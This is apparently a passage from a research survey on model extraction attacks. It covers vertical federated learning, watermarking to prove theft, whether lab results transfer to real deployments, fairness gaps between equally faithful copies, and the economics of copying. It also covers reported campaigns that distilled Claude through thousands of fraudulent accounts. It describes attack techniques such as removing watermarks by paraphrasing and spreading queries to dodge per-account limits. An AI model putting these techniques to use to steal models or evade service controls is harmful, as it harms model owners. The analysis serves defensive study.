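A bank can't protect its top model from model completion by monitoring queries, because the attack sends it none. VTarbel, however, learns from the predictions that the system returns to every party, so the bank can withhold them from the retailer if the retailer doesn't need them.

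### Proving the theft afterwards

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a model, as Khaled and colleagues point out, but it helps the owner prove later that a suspicious model is a copy. For example, the owner can choose some secret inputs and answer them with random wrong labels. A surrogate trained on those answers may repeat the wrong labels, while an independently trained model would match them only by luck.

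Suppose there are 20 secret inputs and an independent model has a 10% chance of matching the wrong label on each. The chance that it matches at least ten is about seven in a million, so ten matches would be strong evidence of copying.

Surrogates are worst at copying the victim's mistakes. In one of Oliynyk's experiments, the surrogate repeated only 21% of them. At that rate it would match about four of the 20 wrong labels, and an independent model has a 13% chance of matching at least that many. With 200 secret inputs, the surrogate would match about 42, and an independent model would have only about a three-in-a-million chance of doing so. But marking more inputs also increases the number of wrong answers an honest customer might receive.

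A thief may also try to remove the watermark before training the surrogate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests this for language models, with attackers who see only the text that the victim returns and don't know the watermark's rules. Some of them run the text through a paraphrasing program or translate it from English to French and back, then train the surrogate on the result. The benchmark measures how much of the watermark remains in the surrogate, how capable the surrogate is, and how closely it behaves like the victim. The last two measurements are important because rewriting can also destroy useful information, and a watermark still protects the victim if it can be removed only by making the copy worthless.

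In VFL, a watermark may never help the retailer, even if it survives extraction. An owner normally tests a suspicious model by sending it the watermark's secret inputs, but the bank would run its copy of the retailer's bottom model on its own computers, where the retailer can't query it. Unless the contract lets the retailer inspect those computers, the first sign of theft may be that the bank stops sending customer IDs.

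## How far do these results carry over to real deployments?

Researchers usually build a VFL system by splitting one public dataset. *Model Rake* gives each of four parties a quarter of a table's columns, so every party has a correctly matched record for every row. A real bank would have to match purchased shopping records to the retailer's embeddings, and some records would be incomplete, out of date or about the wrong person. The clean data therefore makes PISTE look more effective than it would be in a real deployment. The experiments vary the number of parties, rows and layers, but not the quality of the records.

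Slices of one dataset also contain overlapping information. Either half of a photograph of a horse is often enough to recognise the horse, whereas shopping records may predict defaults poorly. This overlap favours model completion, which relies on the retailer's own features. Model completion did badly on Fu and colleagues' advertising table when the attacker held few features. Many split learning experiments use images, although separate organisations seldom hold parts of the same image.

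Tests can overstate or understate the risk of extraction if the deployment has a different number of parties. Zhang and colleagues tested two to ten parties on Covertype and found that noise and pruning protected the bottom models less as the number rose. The bottom models in a system with only a bank and a retailer could therefore be harder to copy than the usual four-party test suggests. However, the top model is harder for a passive party to copy when there are more parties, because that party has less influence.

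A larger surrogate helps only if the attacker can train it properly. In the *Model Rake* experiments, a deeper surrogate did better than one with the victim's own architecture. In *SECURITYNET*, however, when Zhang and colleagues replaced their ResNet-18 surrogate with a larger network, WRN-50, the copies' accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% for house-number models, 29.0% for CIFAR-10 models and 47.3% for CIFAR-100 models. They had trained the smaller surrogates for only 30 passes over the data, so the larger network may have needed longer training.

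The source of the auxiliary data probably matters more than the amount. In *Model Rake*, the attacker has a random tenth of the victim's table, with the same columns, units and mix of records. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of data but not its source. Tests that used data from other sources, mostly on images, usually produced worse copies of the victim's model.

Assuming unlimited queries overstates what an attacker can do if they have to pay for each query or avoid detection. For example, the gradient-matching attack on split federated learning became much weaker with a tenth of the queries. The assumption is more realistic in VFL, because a bank receives many embeddings during normal work. The bank is more likely to lack the features behind those embeddings than to lack queries, since it submits only customer IDs.

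The victims in many experiments may also be too easy to copy. *SECURITYNET* tested 389 public models that their developers had mostly tuned for accuracy, and gave the attacker half of each model's training data. The copies kept 95% of the victims' average accuracy on house numbers and 80% on CIFAR-10, but only half on ImageNet (36.3% compared with 73.1%), which has 1,000 classes. Short training may also explain some of this gap. These results are less relevant to VFL on tabular data, where bottom models tend to be small because the parties divide both the data and the network.

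### Copies that agree equally well with the victim

Agreement measures how many of a copy's predictions match the victim model's, but not which people the mismatches affect. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 of 100 reliable applicants in each of two ethnic groups. One copy makes the same decisions, except that it rejects five more people in each group. Another rejects ten more in the first group and no more in the second. Both copies agree with the lender's model on 190 of the 200 applicants, or 95%. But the first copy approves 75 people in each group, while the second approves 70 in the first group and 80 in the second.

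*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines how much equally faithful copies can differ. The researchers trained one victim model per dataset and extracted it with two standard attacks. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to make slightly different versions of each surrogate. They sampled 5,000 versions, or 500 for a text task, at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

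This is a cheap way to sample a Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is less than $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model $h_0$. Retraining thousands of surrogates would take far longer. For $n$ people and a set of models $S$, the study measures discrepancy $\delta$ and ambiguity $\alpha$:

$$\delta = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

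Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that any single version changes. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes in at least one version. If three versions each change one prediction out of ten, each for a different person, discrepancy is 10% and ambiguity is 30%.

The table gives results in percent. The ambiguity and discrepancy figures cover dropout rates up to 3% on the three census tasks and all ten rates on the chest X-rays.

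| Task | Agreement with the victim | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | mostly above 85 | 20–74 | 8–10 |
| Employment | about 94 or more | 28–65 | 3.8–5 |
| Living in the same home as a year ago | above 94 | 40–100 | close to 0 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | about 96 | 30–74 | below 4.4 |

The ambiguity figures are so high partly because the researchers sampled so many versions. Ambiguity can be as high as the number of versions times the discrepancy, so with 5,000 versions, a discrepancy of only 0.02% could produce an ambiguity of 100%. A thief normally uses one copy, so discrepancy better shows how much the choice of copy matters. For income, that choice could still change up to a tenth of the predictions.

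The study also uses Rashomon Capacity to measure how much the predicted probabilities vary across versions of the model. The paper defines it as $2^C$, which can't be below 1, so the reported values of 0.22 to 0.69 for income are presumably $C$, in bits. For two classes, $C$ is 0 if every version gives the same probabilities, and 1 if one version is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no".

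The researchers compared white and Black people in the census data using four measures of fairness:

- Statistical parity compares how often each group receives a positive prediction.
- Equal opportunity compares only the people whose true outcome is positive.
- Predictive equality compares only the people whose true outcome is negative.
- Equalised odds adds the gaps in equal opportunity and predictive equality.

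These gaps varied considerably between copies for income and employment, but little for the question about moving home. The paper plots the differences but doesn't state their size. Its discussion contradicts its results by naming moving home, instead of employment, as one of the tasks with large differences.

The study may underestimate how much copies can vary, because dropout produces only models close to one surrogate, and each surrogate had the victim's architecture. But the researchers applied dropout only to surrogates. If the victims vary just as much under dropout, the results reflect a general property of these networks, and extraction may add little to that variation.

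A bank that replaces the retailer's bottom model with a copy could have the same problem, because high overall agreement can hide changes in who gets a loan. The variation may be smaller if the bank fits the copy to embeddings, since embeddings determine the bottom model more closely than predictions do. The study does not test this.

### When copying is worth the cost

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) questioned the common assumption that copying a model is cheaper than training one. At $0.04 per image, Amazon's labelling service would have charged $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. An attack that generates its own images, similar to MAZE, needed 20 million queries, so it would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012.

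An attacker who queries with only 3,000 real images could pay up to $0.80 per query before spending $2,400. But this calculation compares a cheap copy with a much better model. Even with 10% of the victim's training data, the copy reached only 79.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.54%. With 50% of the data, it reached 92.09%.

Shafran and colleagues also trained models on the same inputs using the victim's probabilities, its predicted labels, or the true labels as targets. All three gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In this setting, using the victim mainly saves the attacker the cost of labelling, which can still be valuable where labels are expensive, as with medical images.

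Extra queries with other data help most when the attacker has few suitable samples. On CIFAR-10, they improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of it. Most of this benefit disappeared when the victim gave deliberately misleading answers to unusual inputs. An attacker then needed more suitable data or a very large number of queries.

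A fair test of extraction therefore includes a model that the attacker trains independently on the same data. Gao and Zhang, Li and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues all include this baseline. For model completion, Fu's and Tan's teams include a similar baseline that starts from an untrained bottom model.

The PISTE results in *Model Rake* have no such baseline. On Covertype, the attacker has about 60,000 auxiliary rows, and Zhang and colleagues give the server all the labels. The attacker might have trained an accurate model on these rows without copying anything, so the surrogate pipeline's accuracy doesn't show how much the attacker gained from the theft.

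For the bank, copying the retailer's bottom model doesn't remove the need for shopping data. The copy takes shopping features as input, so the bank has to buy a record for every customer it scores. Suppose the retailer charges $r$ per customer, a purchased record costs $b$, and the bank buys $n$ records to train the surrogate. If it later scores $N$ customers, copying saves money only if

$$N r > (n + N)\,b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N(r - b) > n b .$$

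With $r = \$0.50$, $b = \$0.30$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bank breaks even after 15,000 customers. If a record costs as much as the retailer's service, the bank never breaks even. The same formula applies if the bank trains its own model, so if that takes 50,000 records, it breaks even after 75,000 customers. Extraction is therefore worthwhile when it needs far fewer records than independent training, or gives a much better model with the same number. The calculation leaves out the costs of computing, possible legal action, and making a new copy when the retailer retrains its model.

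### Copying outside the laboratory

The studies of extraction in VFL report experiments on the researchers' own systems, and none documents a theft from a working system. This doesn't show that such thefts never happen, because a retailer probably wouldn't notice a copy running on the bank's own computers.

There is much more evidence of copying for language models, whose developers sell access over the internet. In early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of using its models' outputs to train other models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges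 per account, so some attackers can spread their queries widely enough to make per-account limits much less effective.

The table combines the breakdown in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) with later figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
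|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi took real users' conversations with the companies' own models, sent them to Claude, and trained on its replies. A company that runs a similar service already has realistic auxiliary data, which the attackers in many lab studies lack.

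The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says copying considerably reduced the time and money they needed to develop advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from other models.

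These accounts give good reason to believe that large-scale copying happens, but they don't measure how well it works. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic, which says it is the victim. An Anthropic employee called the improvement in the other companies' models "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't quantify it precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The three accused companies had not replied to Fox News' request for comment. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how closely the resulting models agree with Claude, and a company that wants a better coding model doesn't need to reproduce Claude's mistakes.

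The scale of the copying suggests that Shafran's conclusion about cheap image labels doesn't extend to language models. A correct solution to a difficult programming task is an expensive label, because someone with the right skills would otherwise have to write it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) said that, on early evidence, new countermeasures had reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

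These results don't show how likely extraction is in VFL. A language-model customer can choose any prompt and receives text that can train another model in skills useful for many tasks. A bank in ordinary VFL submits customer IDs and receives embeddings. It can use a copied bottom model only if it also has matching shopping data and a compatible top model. The bank also has a known business partner and could lose its contract, whereas the language-model attackers could replace banned accounts. But the bank receives detailed embeddings without sending any suspicious queries.
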